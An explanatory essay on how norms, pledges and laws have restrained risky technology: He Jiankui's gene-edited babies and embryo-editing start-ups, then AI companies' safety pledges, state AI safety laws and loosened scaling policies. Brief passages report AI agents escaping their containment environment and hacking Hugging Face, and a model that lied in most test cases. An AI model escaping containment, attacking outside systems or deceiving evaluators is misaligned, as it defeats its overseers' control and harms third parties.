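The disapproval was overwhelming. More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a statement calling the work "crazy". Wang and Yang (2019), in *Gene-edited babies*, wrote that He's presentation showed a poor understanding of both genetics and medical ethics. He Jiankui lost his university post and the leadership of his company. Investigators in Guangdong province said that he had forged documents and evaded supervision in pursuit of fame, though they released no proof.

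In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports that one colleague received two years and a fine of 1 million yuan, and another a suspended sentence of 18 months and a fine of 500,000 yuan. The charge was practising medicine without a licence. *Human genome editing*, an article on preventing rogue actors, notes that all three pleaded guilty and that the court found they had knowingly violated Chinese regulations and ethical principles.

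China then passed a law that specifically covered the offence. Since March 2021, its criminal code has punished implanting edited or cloned embryos in serious cases, with up to seven years in prison for the worst. In 2024, new ethical guidelines ruled out clinical research on heritable editing. The scientists' position became less clear. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, the organizers of the Hong Kong summit said the risks were still too great for trials, but also that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards them.

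He Jiankui has served his sentence. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely said in a talk that He had resumed gene-editing research without government support, according to a summary in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025).

### What has held others back

The norm failed to protect the three children, the last of whom was born in 2019. No other scientist is known to have produced a baby from an edited embryo since then. But people know about He's experiment because he wanted them to, and a clinic that sold the service discreetly might never be discovered. Even if nobody has repeated the experiment, law, technical difficulty and lack of demand could each be a large part of the reason.

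Law cannot explain all of this restraint. Greely points out in Stanford Law School's *The First Gene-edited Babies* that most countries have no law on the subject. In the United States, a rider that Congress attaches to spending bills every year stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials that involve edited embryos. An American doctor could avoid the rider by going abroad, as the New York fertility doctor John Zhang did with another forbidden technique, mitochondrial replacement, which uses a donor's egg to replace faulty DNA outside the cell nucleus. He treated a patient in Mexico, and the baby's birth was reported in 2016. No American doctor is known to have done the same with gene editing, which suggests that something besides American law has restrained its use. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Britain had already legalized mitochondrial replacement,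 so Zhang risked less disapproval, and his technique did not require cutting DNA.

Technical difficulty cannot be the whole explanation either, since He Jiankui produced children with the methods of 2017. It deters careful doctors and companies that would be ruined if a child were harmed. The moral objection also depends partly on the risk of harming a child, so safer tools will weaken both restraints.

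In 2019, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to implant edited embryos. He said he would seek official approval, but the health ministry called the idea premature, and he has reported no pregnancy. The government refused him, though the norm probably influenced its answer.

Laboratory editing of embryos in the United States is a better test of disapproval alone. Congress bars most federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos, but scientists can use private money. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* quotes the biologist Alexis Komor, who said that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work and that a Columbia University team led by Dieter Egli may have broken it in 2026. The team used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, and most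 of the edited embryos were mosaics. Egli had ethical approval and no plan to start a pregnancy, and the 2015 statement had expressly endorsed such research, so he broke an informal custom at most. Still, the custom did not hold once a capable team had other funding.

Dropping the rider while professional opinion stayed the same would give a clearer test of the norm. If companies still refused to start pregnancies despite good safety results, that would be strong evidence that the norm restrains them, while a rush of applications would suggest that the law had been the main restraint.

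### The companies since 2025

In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie unveiled a company then called Manhattan Project, which NPR (2025) described as the first to announce plans to try to create gene-edited babies. That autumn another company, Preventive, said it had secured $30 million, which Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025) called the largest known investment in the field. Preventive's backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and his husband, according to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s Plausible Path to the Designer Baby Business*. Tie's Manhattan Project closed in March 2026 after its founders came into conflict, and she started Origin Genomics the same month.

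| Company | Stated aim | Stated limits or plans |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Find out whether editing can safely correct devastating genetic conditions | Says it does only preclinical research |
| Manhattan Genomics (formerly Manhattan Project) | End genetic disease | Campaigned to revise the American rider before it closed |
| Origin Genomics | Correct mutations that cause severe inherited disease | Research only, within the United States and under an independent ethics board |
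| Bootstrap Bio | Make genetic technology as ordinary as eyeglasses, with intelligence part of the pitch | Has considered trials of gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras |

The companies give up little by accepting these limits while the technique is unready and the law forbids pregnancies, so accepting them is weak evidence of how they will act later. They may also find it commercially hard to keep to serious disease, because at-risk couples can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve parents who would pass one of 19 single-gene disorders to every embryo. At a meeting of enthusiasts in Berkeley in June 2025, the biologist Max Berry concluded that heritable editing is useful only for enhancement, such as making children taller or smarter.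 Most scientists doubt that editing could reliably raise intelligence, which depends on very many genes, but a company might find customers anyway.

### Moratorium or permissive places

In May 2025 three organizations representing scientists and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call that November in response to reports about the new companies (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) base the case for a moratorium on lack of medical need, unproven safety, and unsettled questions of ethics and governance. Many of the organizations' members sell or develop somatic treatments, and a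 scandal over babies harmed by editing could hurt them too, so they have a business interest in restraint as well as a moral objection.

Benjamin Hurlbut also argues that some parents might edit their children reluctantly, because others were doing it and they feared their own would fall behind. A moratorium would protect these parents from a race they would rather avoid, just as a pledge can protect developers who would hold back if others did.

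Opponents of a moratorium fear that it would stop careful teams and leave the work to people in places with weak rules. Tie told NPR that she wanted to work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". Some evidence supports the fear. Lombardi recalled that He Jiankui had asked him to find investors for "genetic medical tourism" based in China or Thailand. Berry told the Berkeley meeting that someone with enough money could probably implant edited embryos abroad within one to two years, whereas the three organizations think the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive might work overseas, but the company denied that it was working towards a baby, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*.

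Scientists already disagreed about a moratorium in 2019, when several leading researchers proposed one in *Nature*. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* describes the proposal as an agreement between countries to allow no pregnancies from edited embryos unless certain conditions were met. Such an agreement would apply in some of the permissive places, where a call from professional societies binds nobody.

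A company that moves abroad still faces some restraints, though. It needs skilled embryologists, investors and patients, and it may want FDA approval later. The Broad Institute, which licenses important versions of CRISPR, told Undark that its written licences prohibit heritable editing in humans. These pressures most affect a company that hopes to become a respectable medical business. A small clinic with a private backer and wealthy customers could ignore most of them, and it would be the least likely to test its methods properly first.

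In late September 2026, Origin Genomics was still testing its technology on cells. Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that the company hoped to show that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweighed the risks.

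## AI companies' pledges of 2023 and 2024, and the laws that followed

The embryo-editing companies have promised to stay within limits that American law already sets, but the AI companies that made promises at the White House in July 2023 faced no such law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on eight voluntary commitments with President Biden's administration. Eight more companies joined that September, among them Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, and Apple joined in July 2024. Many of these companies later promised to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities a company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. California law now requires the largest developers to publish one, and New York law will from 1 January 2027.

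### What the companies promised

The companies told the White House that they would:

- test models before release, partly by red-teaming, in which staff and outsiders try to make a model do harmful things
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
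- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly what their models can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate
- give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

The July version of these promises applied to models more powerful than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4, while the September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best one. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

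The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. When the White House (2023) announced the second group, it said it was moving "urgently on regulatory action". In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre, the Washington think tank's director of studies, called the promises a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation.

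In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included the large American developers, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China and Samsung from South Korea. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the commitments. In its framework, each company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, explain how it had chosen the thresholds, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the thresholds.

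This went much further than anything on the White House list, but each company would set its own thresholds, with advice from others such as its home government, and judge for itself whether a model had crossed them. It could change its approach later if it publicly explained why, and could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

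Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had written a report on AI safety for the summit, welcomed the pledge but said that regulation would have to accompany it, according to Tech Monitor. There was already some reason to doubt that a pledge would be enough. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to allow testing of their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British government's AI Safety Institute access for this testing.

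### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made the first comprehensive check of whether companies kept their 2023 promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it.

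For each of the 16 companies, Wang and colleagues looked for evidence in documents the company had published by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. The two agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was about 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero. The body of the published paper also gives averages of 53.3% overall and 22.9% for model weights, but 22.9% is too high to be consistent with the companies' scores.

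The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. The gap was wider between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Inflection, which signed in July 2023 but was not a member, scored 37%.

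These gaps can't show that signing changed any company's behavior, because the study has no scores from before July 2023 or for companies that never signed. The early signers may have been the companies already doing most of what they promised.

### Disclosure and conduct

The main objection to the study is that it measures what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could guard its model weights well, publish nothing about it and score zero. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. Companies can also have good reasons for secrecy. Details of their security might help a thief, and companies may not be free to reveal what they have told a government.

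Wang and colleagues concede all of this, but argue that it is fair to judge companies on public evidence because they made these promises prominently and in public and have said that they support transparency. At least one company met each of the indicators on model weights, which suggests that others could disclose more without weakening their security. This is a good argument for asking companies to publish evidence, but a score of zero still does not prove that a company broke its promise.

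The scores may also be too generous in places. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers were stricter with Salesforce, which claimed credit for encouraging outsiders to report flaws but got no point because it had not specified that its reward programme covered its AI systems.

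### Whether companies kept the cheapest promises

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Takes part in a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Reports which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-teams for every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
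| Empowers its trust and safety team | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Supports initiatives to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Much of this pattern fits the suspicion that companies kept the promises that burdened them least. Describing what a model can do also advertises it, and every company earned the point for a forum by joining a consortium that the US government had set up. Red-teaming a model for every named risk takes skilled staff and time, and might reveal a reason to delay the release. Letting a government institute examine the model might also reveal one. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met either of those two indicators.

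Cost doesn't explain other results as well. Paying outsiders to report flaws is cheap for a large company, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment and the average was 34%. Helping citizens understand AI isn't the most expensive commitment either. Marking AI-generated content takes engineering work, but the eight companies whose models produce sound or images averaged 84% on it. Most of them sat on the steering committee of an industry body that sets standards for marking content, so they had already agreed on how to do it.

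The low scores on model weights are also hard to interpret, because several of the companies that scored zero mostly did not develop models and had few weights to protect. The cost of keeping each promise probably explains part of the pattern, but the study did not measure it, and secrecy and vague wording could explain much of the rest.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The main Seoul promise was easier for outsiders to check, because companies had committed to publishing a framework by February 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, kept a public tracker and found after the deadline that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*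 reports that the watchdog also found strengths in the frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which dealt with specific dangers such as misuse in biological weapons.

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows that ten of the sixteen original signers published a framework in some form. Of the other six, Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on devices. Four more companies joined after the summit. Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, while 01.AI and Minimax did not. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted only twelve companies with a framework in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

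Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft on time, and it consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher's analysis for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The company then set itself a new deadline of 10 May and missed that too (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). A fuller framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August, six months after the Paris summit.

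None of the companies that published their frameworks late or not at all faced a formal penalty, because the commitments included none. The companies that published on time did not withdraw their frameworks in response, though Anthropic later dropped its central promise to pause development.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card, the document in which a company reports how it built and tested a model. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that the omission appeared to break promises Google had made to the White House and at an international summit.

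A week later Google made a preview version available with a six-page model card. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, describes the preview as essentially the same model. The card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added that "third party external testers" had taken part, but did not name them.

In August, a group of British lawmakers wrote in an open letter to Google that the delay was a "failure to honour" its commitment and "a troubling breach of trust", according to Fortune (2025). A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. But Google also said it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it.

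The case against Google is strongest under the White House commitments. Google had agreed to report on major releases more powerful than the best existing models, and by its own account Gemini 2.5 Pro qualified. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a model, so a card that came three weeks late does not clearly break it. But the companies also promised in Seoul to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part in assessing their models. Google did not explain this in its first card, and it did not state in the later reports that PauseAI checked whether any government had been involved.

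The dispute brought Google several months of bad publicity but no fine, and the model stayed on the market. In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025). The company had never signed the White House commitments, but it had promised in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and risks. There is no evidence that xAI was following Google's example. Still, Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues found that students stopped complying when a breach was visible and went unpunished.

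### From promise to duty

In 2024, soon after the Seoul summit, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after eight of the state's members of Congress had intervened. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that under this law the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies some power to check. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The European Union's AI Act instead set duties first and then offered companies a voluntary code of practice as a way to meet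 them.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models, with fines from August 2026 |
| Central duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same, and register with the state | Assess and reduce the serious risks of the most powerful models |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
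| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

New York's law applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The incident reports will be exempt from the state's public records law, so officials will learn things that a company's rivals and customers will not. This may encourage candour, but companies that will keep to the rules only if others do can't get that assurance from the reports. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) adds that a similar law in Illinois will start in 2027.

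The American fines are tiny compared with what a company might gain by skipping safety measures. Gallagher notes that investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion. If breaking its framework raised that value by a thousandth, the company would gain $730 million, or 730 times California's largest fine for one violation. The European fine is more serious. A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, roughly what Anthropic was reportedly approaching in early 2026, could owe up to $600 million. A legitimate developer may fear a lawsuit more than the fine, because customers and investors would see a state accusing it of breaking a safety law.

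Insiders have exposed some of the worst secret breaches, including Biopreparat, so protecting whistleblowers matters as much as the size of the fines. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies.

### Refusing to sign the European code

The European Commission published its code of practice in July 2025. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each of their most powerful models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, as did Mistral, which had not published a framework after Seoul. Meta, which had published one, refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but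 not those on transparency and copyright.

Refusing to sign the code changed less than it would have under a purely voluntary agreement. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the AI Act and show its compliance another way. The Commission also warned that such companies might receive more requests for information. Meta avoided the code's procedures and kept the freedom to argue about what the Act requires. In the race model of Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, honest pledgers race against anyone who refuses to pledge. A law that also covers refusers gives signers less reason to race.

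### Alleged breaches since the laws passed

xAI appeared to break its August 2025 framework a week after publishing it. The framework promised that the company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK, but xAI then released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%, according to Gallagher. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the company had at most broken a promise.

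Two disputes in February 2026 fell within the period the law covers. One concerned OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was clear.

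The other dispute concerned an update to a reasoning mode of Google's Gemini 3. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Under its framework, Google was to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the earlier model's evaluations applied to the update, then added that Google had run more. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated mode had already been running on this new model.

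If the critics are right, and if these were the frameworks the companies had adopted to comply with SB 53, both companies may have broken the law. As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have fined or sued anyone under it. The law also doesn't stop a company from promising less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it, much less detailed than its voluntary policy, which remained outside the law. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance document, because the company designed it to be easy to satisfy.

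In the most serious incident of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider the incident serious enough to meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Wiener said that dropping SB 1047 for a narrower law had been a mistake. New York's law might not have covered the hack either. It counts a developer's loss of control of a model as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and it sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

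New York is nonetheless preparing to enforce its law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James had announced a dedicated team on 17 November, about six weeks before the law was due to take effect.

### Attempts to override the states

Federal politicians have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those laws. Gallagher notes that the White House's recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification.

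Congress had passed no general rules for private AI systems by 4 November 2026, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). If it overrode the state laws without replacing them, safety frameworks would again be voluntary in the United States, though companies operating in Europe would still have duties there.

### Whether the pledges prepared the law or delayed it

The central duty in SB 53 closely resembles the Seoul promise, but the law adds a fine for violations. Large developers had already written frameworks, so they could hardly tell legislators that writing one was impossible. Gallagher thinks a law had to build on the industry's existing approach to pass. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right way to start regulating a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

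California's SB 53 may also have prompted xAI to act when its pledge had not done so in time. The company missed two voluntary deadlines in 2025, then updated its framework on 30 December, two days before the law took effect. xAI (2025) states that the new version complies with the law.

But the pledges may also have given governments a reason to wait. The Biden administration talked of urgent regulation and then issued an executive order, which President Trump later rescinded. In 2024 Computer Weekly asked Britain's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

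Companies also resisted when states tried to make such promises binding. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53. 張 writes, without giving a source, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year and then endorsed it a month after the governor signed it. A company that intends to keep a promise loses little when the promise becomes a legal duty, so the lobbying suggests that companies wanted to remain free to change their minds. They may also have feared lawsuits or different rules in every state.

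The argument that the pledges delayed legislation is the weaker of the two, because it depends on what governments would have done without them. Congress might have passed nothing anyway. California's legislature passed SB 1047 within months of the Seoul summit, but the governor vetoed it. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021, before any of these pledges, and completed it while companies were making them.

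The pledges probably influenced the content of the American laws more than their timing. Legislators modeled the laws on the companies' own frameworks, so the laws required little that the leading developers were not already doing. The laws left out the strongest promise made in Seoul, which was not to deploy a model if the company cannot keep its risks below the company's threshold. California and New York hold a company to that promise only if its own framework includes it.

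## Company safety policies that loosen when rivals do not comply

A promise in a company's safety framework is unilateral. Rivals have not promised the same in return, so they owe Anthropic nothing for keeping its policy and could not claim to be cheated if Anthropic broke it. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, describes its own as protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting". A company can also rewrite its framework, although laws now require the largest developers to follow whatever framework they have published. Since that statement, both Anthropic and OpenAI have rewritten their frameworks so that their restraint depends partly on how careful their rivals are.

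### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities. Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models were about to need stronger protections than it had ready.

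Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in method). It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a warning came before the next level's protections were in place, the company would stop training. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

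A footnote in Anthropic's policy said that other companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk, but that this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", citing the danger of a "race to the bottom". It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its rules after consulting governments, and would explain why in public as far as it could.

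### How the promise changed

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. By May 2025, the policy had a footnote that reversed this commitment in one case. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own addition to the risk would be small. It would then also admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate. The policy's change log doesn't mention this reversal.

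Anthropic had relaxed other parts of its safety policy for reasons unrelated to rivals. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished some tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Neither change looks reckless, and Anthropic said the longer interval would prevent rushed testing. But a company that can change its own rules when they become awkward is under less pressure to follow them than one that needs other people's consent.

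The February 2026 rewrite removed the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) said the new version kept what had worked and made the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

| Version | If Anthropic's own safeguards fall short | If a rival is careless |
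|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
| May 2025 | Use equally strong interim measures, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of comparable models | May lower its own safeguards |
| February 2026 | Promises to delay only if it is well ahead, or if all leading competitors have strong safety measures | May go ahead; needs approval from its board and an outside trust if rivals' risks are a major part of the argument |
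| July 2026 | The same, but "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too | The same |

The 2025 and 2026 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* differ most when the company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under the 2025 footnote, its safeguards stayed in place unless it saw a rival acting dangerously. Under the 2026 text, it is free to go ahead unless it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, or strong evidence that every competitor near the front is careful. The 2026 policy concedes that the company will often lack the information to tell. The second condition is hard to meet even with good information. If Anthropic had five competitors near the front and thought each had an independent 90% chance of having strong safety measures, the chance that all five did would be only 59%.

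### What Anthropic offers instead

Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". The distinction matters little for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of biological weapons, because Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for those models.

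The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises is wider for AI that can dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system show that even the most capable states could not steal it and use it to cause a catastrophe, and that no malicious insider, including the chief executive, could misuse it. It believes safety requires this standard but has declined to promise to meet it. It plans instead to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, and it will publish what it finds.

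Two kinds of public document partly replace the old promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will grade itself on, though the company calls them "not hard commitments" and missing one does not require it to stop anything. Such goals can still produce real work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must explain why the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks. Outsiders must review a report if it covers a model capable of greatly accelerating research and leaves out important information.

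This change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to go ahead with a model whose risks exceeded the company's own thresholds. However, the accord let companies change their approach if they publicly explained why, which Anthropic did. Its members therefore have little basis for objecting when one of them does so.

### OpenAI's clause and its conditions

In April 2025, OpenAI added a narrower exception to its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision,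 with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee, and nobody outside the company has to agree that the rival lacked comparable safeguards.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. Still, like Anthropic's 2025 footnote, the clause puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to loosen its requirements. OpenAI's requirements stand until a rival does something specific, and suspicion that others may cut corners is not enough.

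Other developers' frameworks have dealt with rivals less directly. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. This is vaguer than OpenAI's clause, which lists conditions. Under its framework of that year, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it, so a careless release elsewhere could loosen Meta's rules without anyone invoking an exception.

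### Whether pausing alone makes the world less safe

Anthropic defends the 2026 rewrite by arguing that the danger to society depends on the actions of all developers together. It argues that if one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research and influence policy. The race model supports part of this argument, because an indifferent developer gains when a rival holds back.

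The argument holds better for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so once one unguarded model is on the market, a second may add little danger. With misalignment, however, every carelessly trained model is a separate source of danger, like the independent projects in the race model, so a rival's carelessness doesn't mean that a company's own adds nothing.

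The small-addition argument is also weaker when several companies use it at once. Each may be right that lowering its own safeguards would raise the total risk only slightly, but together they could raise it a great deal. Almost every developer can also point to someone less careful and so regard itself as the responsible one that has to stay in the race.

Anthropic also treats its rivals' conduct as largely fixed. Some rivals might slow down if a leading company did, or speed up on hearing that it would not pause alone. A pause that cost a leading company money might also persuade governments of the danger better than publishing another essay would. Nobody knows how strong these effects would be, because Anthropic has never tried such a pause. In its policy of February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while the others raced ahead, "has not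 yet arisen".

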